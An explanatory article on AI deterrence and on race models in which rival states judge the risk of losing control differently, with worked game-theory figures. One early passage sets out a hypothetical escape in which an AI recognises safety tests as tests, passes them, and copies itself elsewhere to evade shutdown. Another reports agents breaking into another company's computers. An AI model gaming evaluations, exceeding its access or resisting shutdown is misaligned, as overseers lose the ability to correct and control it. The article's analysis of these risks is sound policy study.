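# AI deterrence when rival powers disagree about the risk of losing control

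## Deterrence by threat of sabotage and the assumption of shared fear

AI deterrence is the attempt to keep a rival state from building a dangerously powerful AI system by threatening to sabotage the project or punish the state. The idea comes from the debate about superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. No such system exists. A state that built one and kept control of it might gain more military and economic power than any rival could match. If nobody could control it, every state might be in danger, including the one that built it.

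*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to stop one another's bids for AI dominance, partly because every state should fear an AI that nobody controls. But the leaders of one power may believe in that danger while the leaders of another do not. A state is concerned if its decision-makers take loss of control seriously, and unconcerned if they do not. The perception gap is the difference between two states' estimates of how likely or how harmful loss of control is.

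### Losing control of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

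In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory builds an AI that does AI research as well as the best scientists and a hundred times as fast, and runs ten thousand copies of it day and night. Each generation designs the next. These figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call the process an intelligence recursion and estimate that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. The staff tested their safeguards on the first generation, and after some weeks they no longer understand what the newest systems are doing. One of those systems has acquired a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. Training can produce such a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and kept going to that place after the researchers moved the coin. The staff see odd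 results and order a shutdown, but the system has already copied itself to computers elsewhere. It had also recognised the earlier safety tests as tests, and passed them.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be the default outcome if people started a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find such catastrophes implausible, and in February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of that break-in as evidence that AIs already knowingly violate rules in pursuit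 of reward.

### From nuclear retaliation to sabotage

To deter someone is to keep them from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain. The deterring side can threaten punishment, which leaves the other side able to act but harms it for doing so, or denial, which makes the act fail. Either threat must be credible, meaning that the other side believes the deterring side would carry it out.

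Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers worked mainly by punishment. Each kept enough weapons safe from surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return, a condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a compact version of the reasoning. Let I be the cost of launching a first strike, D the damage from retaliation, and π the probability that the strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal before it can answer. A first strike breaks even only if the prize is worth

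V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of I = 10 and D = 100, a strike with an even chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 120. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be at least 1,000. As π, the chance of disarming the enemy, approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit, so both sides wait. Leaders could differ over how much they minded D, but nuclear tests had shown everyone what it consisted of. No comparable test exists for a runaway superintelligence, so leaders can disagree about what D would be.

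Under MAIM, the trigger for sabotage is a state's bid for sole dominance through AI, above all a project that aims to reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion. Ordinary commercial AI services are supposed to be safe from attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that rivals can distinguish these services from such projects. The rule is still subjective in practice, because a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk.

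The threatened measures escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical attack on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as probably unnecessary, and finally to wider hostilities. All but the last deter by denial, because the racing state would lose what it was trying to build. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a situation that already exists between the AI powers, and that they do not advocate attacks. To maintain deterrence, they recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear to one another, place data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that includes keeping AI chips from terrorists and competing economically. The stalemate they hope for would postpone superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see promise in deterrence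 but think it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress for good.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND argues that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. In his view, the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first to keep the peace. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has visibly happened, while sabotage under MAIM would respond to spies' reports about a research project that has not yet hurt anybody. A state could hardly wait longer, because a rival that already has superintelligence might be beyond reach. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also doubt that the threats would be credible.

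### The two grounds for fear

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival would keep control of it. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, its AI may destroy everyone, including the rival.

Fear of domination by a rival can motivate much of this deterrence without any fear of losing control. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the MAIM argument for general readers in TIME, argues that a Chinese project on the verge of superintelligence would threaten the United States "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". On this reasoning, an American president who thought runaway AI was a fantasy would still have a motive to threaten sabotage, and so would a Chinese leader of the same opinion if the positions were reversed. Threat-based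 restraint, in which a state holds back because it expects a rival to punish or disable its project, can therefore work in principle between two governments that have never considered runaway AI.

Other parts of the argument do depend on shared fear. If no rival can find or reach a project, the threat of sabotage does not deter its builder, and the only restraint left is the builder's own caution. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion depends on the probability they assign to losing control. An unconcerned state puts that probability close to zero.

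States may also disagree about a project that nobody regards as a bid for dominance, such as a small country's laboratory that promises to share its results with the world. A state worried about losing control of AI may still find the risk unacceptable, while an unconcerned state sees nothing to object to. If the worried state sabotages the laboratory, the unconcerned one sees an unprovoked attack on a harmless industry. This is a problem for deterrence by threat of sabotage, which depends on both governments knowing which projects would provoke an attack.

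Maintaining MAIM raises a similar difficulty, mostly for the leading state. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to leave their data centres exposed, as the superpowers limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. A trailing state gains from the leader's exposure, but a leader that fears only domination would give up its advantage for very little, although the threat of sabotage might still force it to. If the leader also fears losing control of its own AI, it benefits from slowing a race that could kill its own people. The same difficulty applies to their proposed way out of the stalemate, a slow recursion under multilateral supervision with a low tolerance for risk. A government unconcerned about losing control might sign such an agreement as a favour or a bargaining chip, but it would have no reason of its own to keep to the limit.

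Even shared fear may not be enough for deterrence, because two governments with identical estimates of the danger could tolerate different levels of risk and so act quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

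### Four beliefs inside one

"Taking the risk seriously" bundles together at least four beliefs, and a government can hold some of them without the others.

A government that expects superintelligence in fifty years has little reason to threaten anyone now, whether it fears domination or accidents. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of rogue AI, but are also less likely to start a preventive war over it. Expert opinion gives these leaders' doubts some support, though less than it used to. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect that level within a decade. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps. A leader who agreed with him could believe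 the technology was close and still see no particular point at which to act.

Another belief is that such a system may escape control. Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement about this to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. A government might accept that AI will become immensely capable but assume that monitoring will catch any misbehaviour in time. That government would fear only a superintelligence that obeys its rival.

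A government can think that AI would probably escape the control of careless developers and still be quite sure that its own precautions are adequate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to race, took the control problem seriously. As Rendall and colleagues relate, he argued that a healthy lead would let America use part of it for safety work when the time came. A government that reasons this way worries about its rival's project but is fairly relaxed about its own, so its worry does not lead it to restrain itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that even actors who try to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then decide the outcome for all.

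The last belief is that the harm would reach everyone. MAIM assumes this, as do many formal models of an AI race. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm shared by the developer and its rival. Smaller accidents might not harm everyone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. A deviation is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage but can be contained with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also describes intermediate possibilities, including permanent outcomes in which humanity survives but no longer matters much.

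Stix and colleagues also found that official definitions of loss of control differ over whether people could recover from it. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement about loss of control while one has in mind a ruined power grid in the country that made the mistake and the other has in mind human extinction. The first government might let its rival run the risk, or even welcome the setback, and would have little reason to threaten anyone to prevent it.

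### Whose belief counts

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on what they think the risk is. "What a state believes" is shorthand for what its decision-makers believe. These are the people who can start a project, stop it, or order an attack on someone else's: a head of state or party leader, a few ministers and security officials, and, to some extent, the executives of any companies building the systems. Scientists and voters matter only as far as they influence these people, so a state can be unconcerned even if many of its researchers are alarmed. An election or reshuffle can change a state's view, and a rival's intelligence service may be slow to notice.

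Disagreement between the two sides' decision-makers raises three questions. The first is which state restrains the other. The concerned state has an additional motive to threaten, but it may also be more afraid of where a confrontation would lead, and an unconcerned state that dreads domination can make threats too. The second is whether the concerned state slows down out of caution and is exploited by its rival, or builds faster out of fear and wins. The third is whether anyone can measure the disagreement, given that leaders have reasons to overstate or hide their fears, and whether accidents or negotiations can close it. The logic of deterrence does not determine whether the United States or China is the concerned state, and each could be concerned about one of the four beliefs and complacent about another.

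## Racing or pausing when only one side expects disaster

Whether a frightened state slows down depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, and game theory is the usual tool for studying this choice. A game lists each side's options and what each side gets from every combination. A side's best response is the option that serves it best given what the other side does. In an equilibrium, no side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Most published models of an AI race give both sides the same estimate of the danger, but it is fairly easy to let the estimates differ and see what changes.

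### Races between rivals who agree about the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work builds on. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so a weaker team can catch up by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

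With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows how capable anyone is. The chance rises to two thirds if both teams' capabilities are public, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest letting enmity vary between teams, but all teams in their model hold the same belief about the risk. A disaster is also never worse for a team than losing, and at full enmity the two are equally bad.

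*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes including loss of control. Both countries have the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks.

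The result depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's expected gain from accelerating while its rival holds back. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, that gain is 1.6. If c is below 1.6, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If c is above 1.6, both holding back and both accelerating are equilibria, and both countries prefer the first.

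Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the model's limitations and say that they would change the payoffs and therefore the choices, but do not work out how. Suppose that one country puts the cost c at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The unconcerned country accelerates in any case. The concerned country then gets 4.4 − c if it holds back and 6 − c if it accelerates, so it accelerates too. It would do the same if it put c at 300. Holding back would not spare it the cost, because in this model one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost on both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. This matters because a concerned country has a reason to slow down alone only if doing so makes disaster less likely.

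Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back if the other does and race if the other races. The RAND model has the same structure when c is high. Their argument is aimed at people who want the United States to race because they assume superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that a technology this powerful would also be ruinous if it escaped control, likely to provoke a war, and a threat to the democracy that built it. A state that believed all this would want to build only if it expected its rival to build. In one of their examples, a state builds even though it thinks doing so carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, because it sees a 20% chance that its rival will build if it does not, and it regards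 that as equally bad.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on both states being rational and well informed. They set aside a rival that has not noticed superintelligence, reasoning that there would be nobody to race against. But a government that trusts its engineers to keep control is in the race, and it would not leave for fear of losing control. It might leave for fear of war or because of worries about who would control the system at home, so a state unconcerned about losing control is not necessarily reckless.

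### The model of Roussel and colleagues

In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause. The more capable state is the frontrunner and the other is the laggard. Four quantities determine whether each one races or pauses.

- The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size into one measure of how far ahead the frontrunner is. It is 0 when the states are level.
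- The winner's advantage, W, is what the first state to build superintelligence gains over the state that comes second. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. Its unit is the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means that disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh the capability gap.

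A pausing state has a safety level of 1 and a racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure as a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which they warn are very uncertain. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

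If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival does as well as if its capability had risen by 0.15, so the speed it gains equals the safety it gives up. If s is a state's own safety level and t is its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C].

Only the winner's safety level matters, because the race ends when one state succeeds. A pausing state can still win, so "pause" in this model means something like building at a fully safe speed. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely, whereas under a permanent ban neither would win.

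Two thresholds follow from the formula. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if C exceeds its cooperation threshold,

(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

It pauses even against a racing rival if C exceeds its unilateral threshold,

(0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the rival's victory more than a disaster. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level. In Trust, both pause if each is confident the other will, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, seeing a chance to overtake.

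Both states have the same C throughout. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about C to future work, but they conjecture that such differences, and how much each state knows about the other's beliefs, would affect whether pausing is rational.

### Giving the two states different fears

The following results come from putting a different C for each state into the preprint's formulas; the preprint does not include them. With the states level, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the cooperation threshold is about 0.76 and the unilateral threshold about 2.16. A state with C below 0.76 always races, and a state with C above 2.16 always pauses. A state with C between the two thresholds does whatever it expects its rival to do.

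| C of the two states | What they do | First state's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.3 | Both race | 50% | 15% |
| 3 and 0.3 | The first pauses, the second races | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Both pause or both race | 50% | 0% or 15% |
| 3 and 1.5 | Both pause | 50% | 0% |

In the top row, one state thinks losing control would be 1.5 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, but it still races. It would pause if its rival did, but the rival races whatever the first state does. Against a racing rival, the concerned state's expected payoff is 0.20 if it races and 0.17 if it pauses. Its concern changes neither state's behavior, and the risk of losing control is 15%, the same as if neither state were concerned. A state's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that its leaders do not believe in the danger, because a moderately concerned state may race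 too.

With C at 3, the concerned state pauses alone. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%, and its rival's rises to 68%. The risk of disaster falls to about 10%, because a careless project now wins only about two times in three. The concerned state is exploited in the sense that its rival's chance of winning safely is almost 58%, compared with 42.5% against an equally unconcerned opponent. Still, by its own estimates, the concerned state does slightly better by pausing than by racing, because the lower risk is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning.

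When both states have C at 1.5, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Each gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.20 if both race. Pausing is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to pause too, so fairly little trust is needed. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, arguing that because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint, inspections can be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

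The bottom row is the most encouraging. A state with C at 3 pauses whatever its rival does, and a rival at 1.5 would rather pause too than take advantage. The rival does not need to trust the more frightened state, because it knows that state will pause. Strong fear on one side can therefore stop the race if the other side is at least moderately worried. The more frightened state pauses alone only if its rival's C is below 0.76.

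In all these cases the states agree that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster and differ only over how bad a disaster would be. A government can take the danger seriously and still have a low C. With W = 1, C = 0 describes a leader who thinks domination by the rival would be just as bad as extinction. Real governments may also disagree about the probability. If r is a state's own estimate of the chance that racing ends in disaster, and the speed gained by racing stays the same, a state at parity will join a rival in pausing when r × (1 + C) is above about 0.26. At r = 15%, the threshold for C is again 0.76. A government that puts the risk at 1% would need a C of more than 25 to pause, and one that puts it at zero would race however bad it thought a disaster would be.

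The thresholds change a lot when the other assumptions change, so none of these figures is an estimate of how real governments would behave. If σ is 0.1, the unilateral threshold rises to almost 9, and the state with C at 3 no longer pauses alone. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.23 and 1.22. The states in the top row of the table would then both pause, with the same beliefs that made them both race before. On these numbers, making defeat less complete does as much to bring about a pause as persuading the unconcerned state that the danger is real, and it may be easier.

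### When one state is ahead

Both thresholds rise with the rival's chance of winning, so they are lower for the frontrunner than for the laggard. The frontrunner would probably win anyway, so it gains little by hurrying, and its own project is the one most likely to cause the disaster. The laggard gives up more by pausing, and its caution protects people only if it wins.

With a gap of 0.2, and the other values as before, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time when both states make the same choice. It will then pause alone if its C is above 0.70, while the laggard will do so only if its C is above 3.63. Suppose again that one state has a C of 1.5 and the other 0.3. If the concerned state is in front, it pauses, the laggard races, and the risk of disaster falls from 15% to 6.6%. The frontrunner still has a 56% chance of winning. If the concerned state is behind, both race and the risk stays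 at 15%. Moderate fear made no difference between equals, but it lowers the risk when the frontrunner holds it and would win more than about 60% of the time if both states made the same choice.

The laggard's fear can matter too, mainly by making it safe for the frontrunner to pause. At this gap, the frontrunner prefers to match a laggard's pause even if its own C is zero, because a disaster would deprive it of a prize it would otherwise probably win. A laggard with C above 3.63 pauses unconditionally, so an unconcerned frontrunner pauses too. If the laggard's C is 3 and the frontrunner's is 0.3, the outcome depends on trust, whereas between equals the same beliefs led the concerned state to pause alone and lose ground. But the frontrunner must still believe that racing carries roughly a 15% risk of disaster. If it thinks the risk is negligible, it has no reason to match a pause.

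### What the one-move game leaves out

Real governments can watch each other and change course. In the top row of the table, the unconcerned state gets 0.38 from a mutual race, 0.50 from a mutual pause, and 0.55 from racing while its rival pauses. It would prefer a mutual pause to the race it ends up in, but it does even better by cheating on a pause. Suppose the two states have agreed to pause, and the concerned one may detect cheating early enough to resume racing as if it had never stopped. The unconcerned state does better by keeping the agreement if it thinks the chance of this is above 28%. The concerned state's threat to resume racing is believable because, with C at 1.5, it prefers racing to being left behind.

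A state with C at 3 cannot credibly threaten to resume racing, because it would rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheats. A rival that knows this can cheat without worrying about that response. In a longer contest, the threat of a renewed race may therefore help a moderately frightened state restrain an unconcerned rival, but a very frightened state would need a different threat, such as sabotage.

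*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. While the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh mainly analyse equilibria in which choices depend only on the current levels of each firm's technology and of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race in every equilibrium of this type. When the risk is high, the firms hold back to stay near the level of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In the middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The one-move game between equals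 also has three ranges of behaviour, which suggests that they do not result from its simplifications.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the firms are pacing and one is ahead, the leader may stop and wait while the follower races to catch up, so the follower's speed is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But both firms in the model know the true risk. Pacing is partly protected because a firm that pauses alone can count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, but an unconcerned rival would not have that wish. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A concerned state facing an unconcerned one would have even more need to see inside its rival's laboratories.

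*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in mechanism for checking that their owners keep to an agreement. In its model, an agreement holds if U × (1 − p) × w is less than 1 for both parties, where U is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first party to cheat goes on to win. The paper uses the same values for both parties, but the model can also be used to estimate how much better detection has to be when only one side expects disaster. With U = 1.5, a party that puts p at 10% would cheat only if w were above 74%, while a party that puts p at zero would cheat once w passed 67%. On these figures, slightly faster detection would lower w enough to deter the unconcerned party. Detection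 would have to improve more if that party valued winning more highly, since at U = 2 it would cheat whenever w was above 50%.

Aarne and Petrie add that a state far enough ahead may refuse to sign, and that the trailing state could then offer concessions. If only the trailing state fears losing control, it might have to make concessions to get restraint that the leader would exercise without them if it shared the fear.

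The one-move game also assumes that each state knows the other's C, which real governments do not. Suppose that a state with C at 1.5 cannot tell whether its rival also has C at 1.5 or is unconcerned at 0.3. If worried states pause whenever they think it worthwhile, this one should pause as long as it puts the chance that its rival is also worried at 30% or more. It will sometimes guess wrong and be overtaken. An unconcerned state therefore has a motive to exaggerate its worries, since it does best by racing while its rival pauses. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Knowing a rival's fears seems to work differently, because it protects a worried state from being overtaken by a rival that was only pretending to be worried, and it lets two worried states pause with confidence.

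A lone pause is less useful when there are more players. If the same contest has three equal states and one pauses while the others race, the paused state's chance of winning falls from 33% to 19%, but the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 12% because two careless projects remain instead of one. Roussel and colleagues also expect pausing to be rational less often with more players.

The game also lets states choose only between racing and pausing. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), lets the United States and China sabotage each other and finds that both do so in a single round, though adding cumulative risks such as misalignment can make cooperation possible. The formula gives every racing state the same 15% risk, but a concerned state may well think that its rival's project would be far more dangerous than its own.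 That belief gives it an extra reason to build first, called the saviour premium, which could outweigh the caution in all the cases above. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* formally models that premium but leaves the case where states have different costs of ruin to future research.

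## When fear makes the concerned state race faster

A state that fears losing control of AI may worry more about its rival's laboratory than about its own. David Tan, a finance researcher, modelled the effect of that worry in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). In his model, the state most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to build first.

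### A disaster that both sides share

Tan looks at the last stage of a race, when two states could each deploy AGI and the first to do so ends the game. Deploying costs I. The AGI is worth V, which changes unpredictably as the technology develops. With probability π the AGI is safe. The state that deployed it, the leader, then keeps most of V, and the other state, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the AGI escapes control and each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

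leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state choosing between leading and following cares about the difference between the lines, and the loss drops out of that difference. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

which does not contain D. Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate the loser. With invented values of I = 10, π = 0.9 and S = 0, a state deploys once V reaches 11.1, whether a disaster would cost it 100 or 100,000. In the nuclear formula, by contrast, a larger D made a first strike less attractive, because a state that held its fire could expect to survive. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a serious AI accident would slow the race by itself.

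A state that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait until V exceeded 22.2, the point where the leader's payoff rises above zero when D = 100. Tan calls the range between 11.1 and 22.2 the "suicide region" because a state there deploys even though it expects a loss. At V = 15, leading is worth −6.5 and following is worth −10. A larger D widens the region by raising its upper limit, while the lower limit stays the same.

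A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in this region already, each aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of the other getting it first. The model does not require both states to be aware of the danger. An unconcerned state with D = 0 also deploys at 11.1, so two states deploy at the same point if they disagree only about how bad a disaster would be. AI development accelerated in both countries in 2024 and 2025, which Tan regards as consistent with his result. The acceleration is equally consistent with leaders not believing the warnings.

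### Believing that the rival is less careful

The disaster cancels out exactly only if both projects are equally safe. Suppose instead that a state puts the chance that its own AGI would be safe at a, and the chance that its rival's would be safe at b. With S = 0, the leader's payoff is aV − (1 − a)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − b)D. The difference is

aV − I + (a − b)D.

The last term is the saviour premium, the cost of disaster multiplied by the extra safety that the state thinks it provides by going first. The state now deploys once V reaches

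(I − (a − b)D) / a.

With I = 10, D = 100 and a = 0.9 again, the threshold is still 11.1 if the state thinks its rival is equally safe. If it puts the rival's safety at 0.8, the premium is 10, which covers the whole investment, and the threshold falls to 0. The state would then deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying first. If it puts the rival's safety at 0.95, the premium is −5 and the threshold rises to 16.7. The concerned state therefore slows down only if it thinks its rival is safer than it is.

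An unconcerned state has no such premium. With D = 0, its threshold is 11.1 whatever it thinks of its rival, or 10 if it is certain that its own AGI would be safe. So a concerned state that thinks its rival is the careless one may well deploy first. It has some grounds for thinking so, because a government that sees no danger is unlikely to spend much on preventing it. The perception gap can therefore make the concerned state race.

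The premium depends on the state staying safer than its rival while it hurries. In Tan's model, safety grows with research time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. A project that would have been 90% safe is then only 80% safe if the state cuts its research time by 30%. A state that rushes that much to forestall an 80%-safe rival is no safer than the rival it feared. Each state can also believe that it is the more careful one, in which case both hurry and at least one is wrong.

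Tan suggests promising the loser part of the prize. With these numbers, a share of one third would close the suicide region between equally safe states. It would not stop a state that puts its rival's safety at 0.8, which would deploy even at V = 0 because it is not racing for the prize. Tan also proposes that every developer post a deposit and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that nobody could pay the ideal deposit, which is twice the cost of the disaster, and it is hard to see who would collect it from a superpower. Better information about the rival, or help with its safety work, looks more promising. If b rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the threshold returns to 11.1, so a concerned state might slow the race by giving its safety research away.

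### Leaders who say they must be first

Tan finds this kind of reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Tan also includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who describes AGI led by democratic America as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives, though Altman's argument is mainly about who would hold power rather than who would lose control of AI.

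Official American statements tend to resemble Altman's. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. These are arguments about national power. There is fairly little evidence that the saviour premium influences governments, as opposed to companies.

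Tan links the premium to the unilateralist's curse, an idea from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers several agents who want only the common good and could each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic agent is enough. Suppose that deploying would be harmful, and that each state has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one deploys is 19% with two states and 41% with five.

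Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage agents from acting alone. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. The curse also fits the saviour premium only loosely. In the original argument, the agent that acts is the one that underestimates the harm, which here would be the unconcerned state, but in Tan's case the concerned state acts. The two effects could reinforce each other, since a state that expects an overconfident rival to deploy has more reason to go first.

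### If the rival might hold back too

Tan's follower always sees its rival deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas his covers an endgame in which the rival's acceleration is a given. If the rival might not deploy, the disaster no longer cancels out. Let ρ be the chance that the rival deploys if the state waits, and suppose that both get zero if neither deploys. The state then deploys once V reaches

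(I + (1 − a)D − ρ(1 − b)D) / a.

Tan does not work out this case. With the same values as before, the thresholds are:

| Rival's safety, as the state sees it | Rival certain to deploy | Rival 50% likely to deploy | Rival certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 22.2 |

With a rival at 0.8, a greater fear of disaster makes the state deploy earlier if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to deploy, and wait if it thinks the chance is below 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in *Against racing to AGI* that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

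The behaviour of company leaders fits the table reasonably well. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and Altman and Musk soon supported him. A person who expects rivals to keep racing can think it right to hurry and still want to slow down if those rivals did too.

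*Racing to Ruin* also models this doubt. Two firms develop at the same speed until they stop for good. While either is developing, there is a constant risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk is high enough that each would rather stop if the other did. But the rival may be a type that never stops, and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh treat this type as irrational, though an unconcerned state could behave the same way for reasons that seem sound to it.

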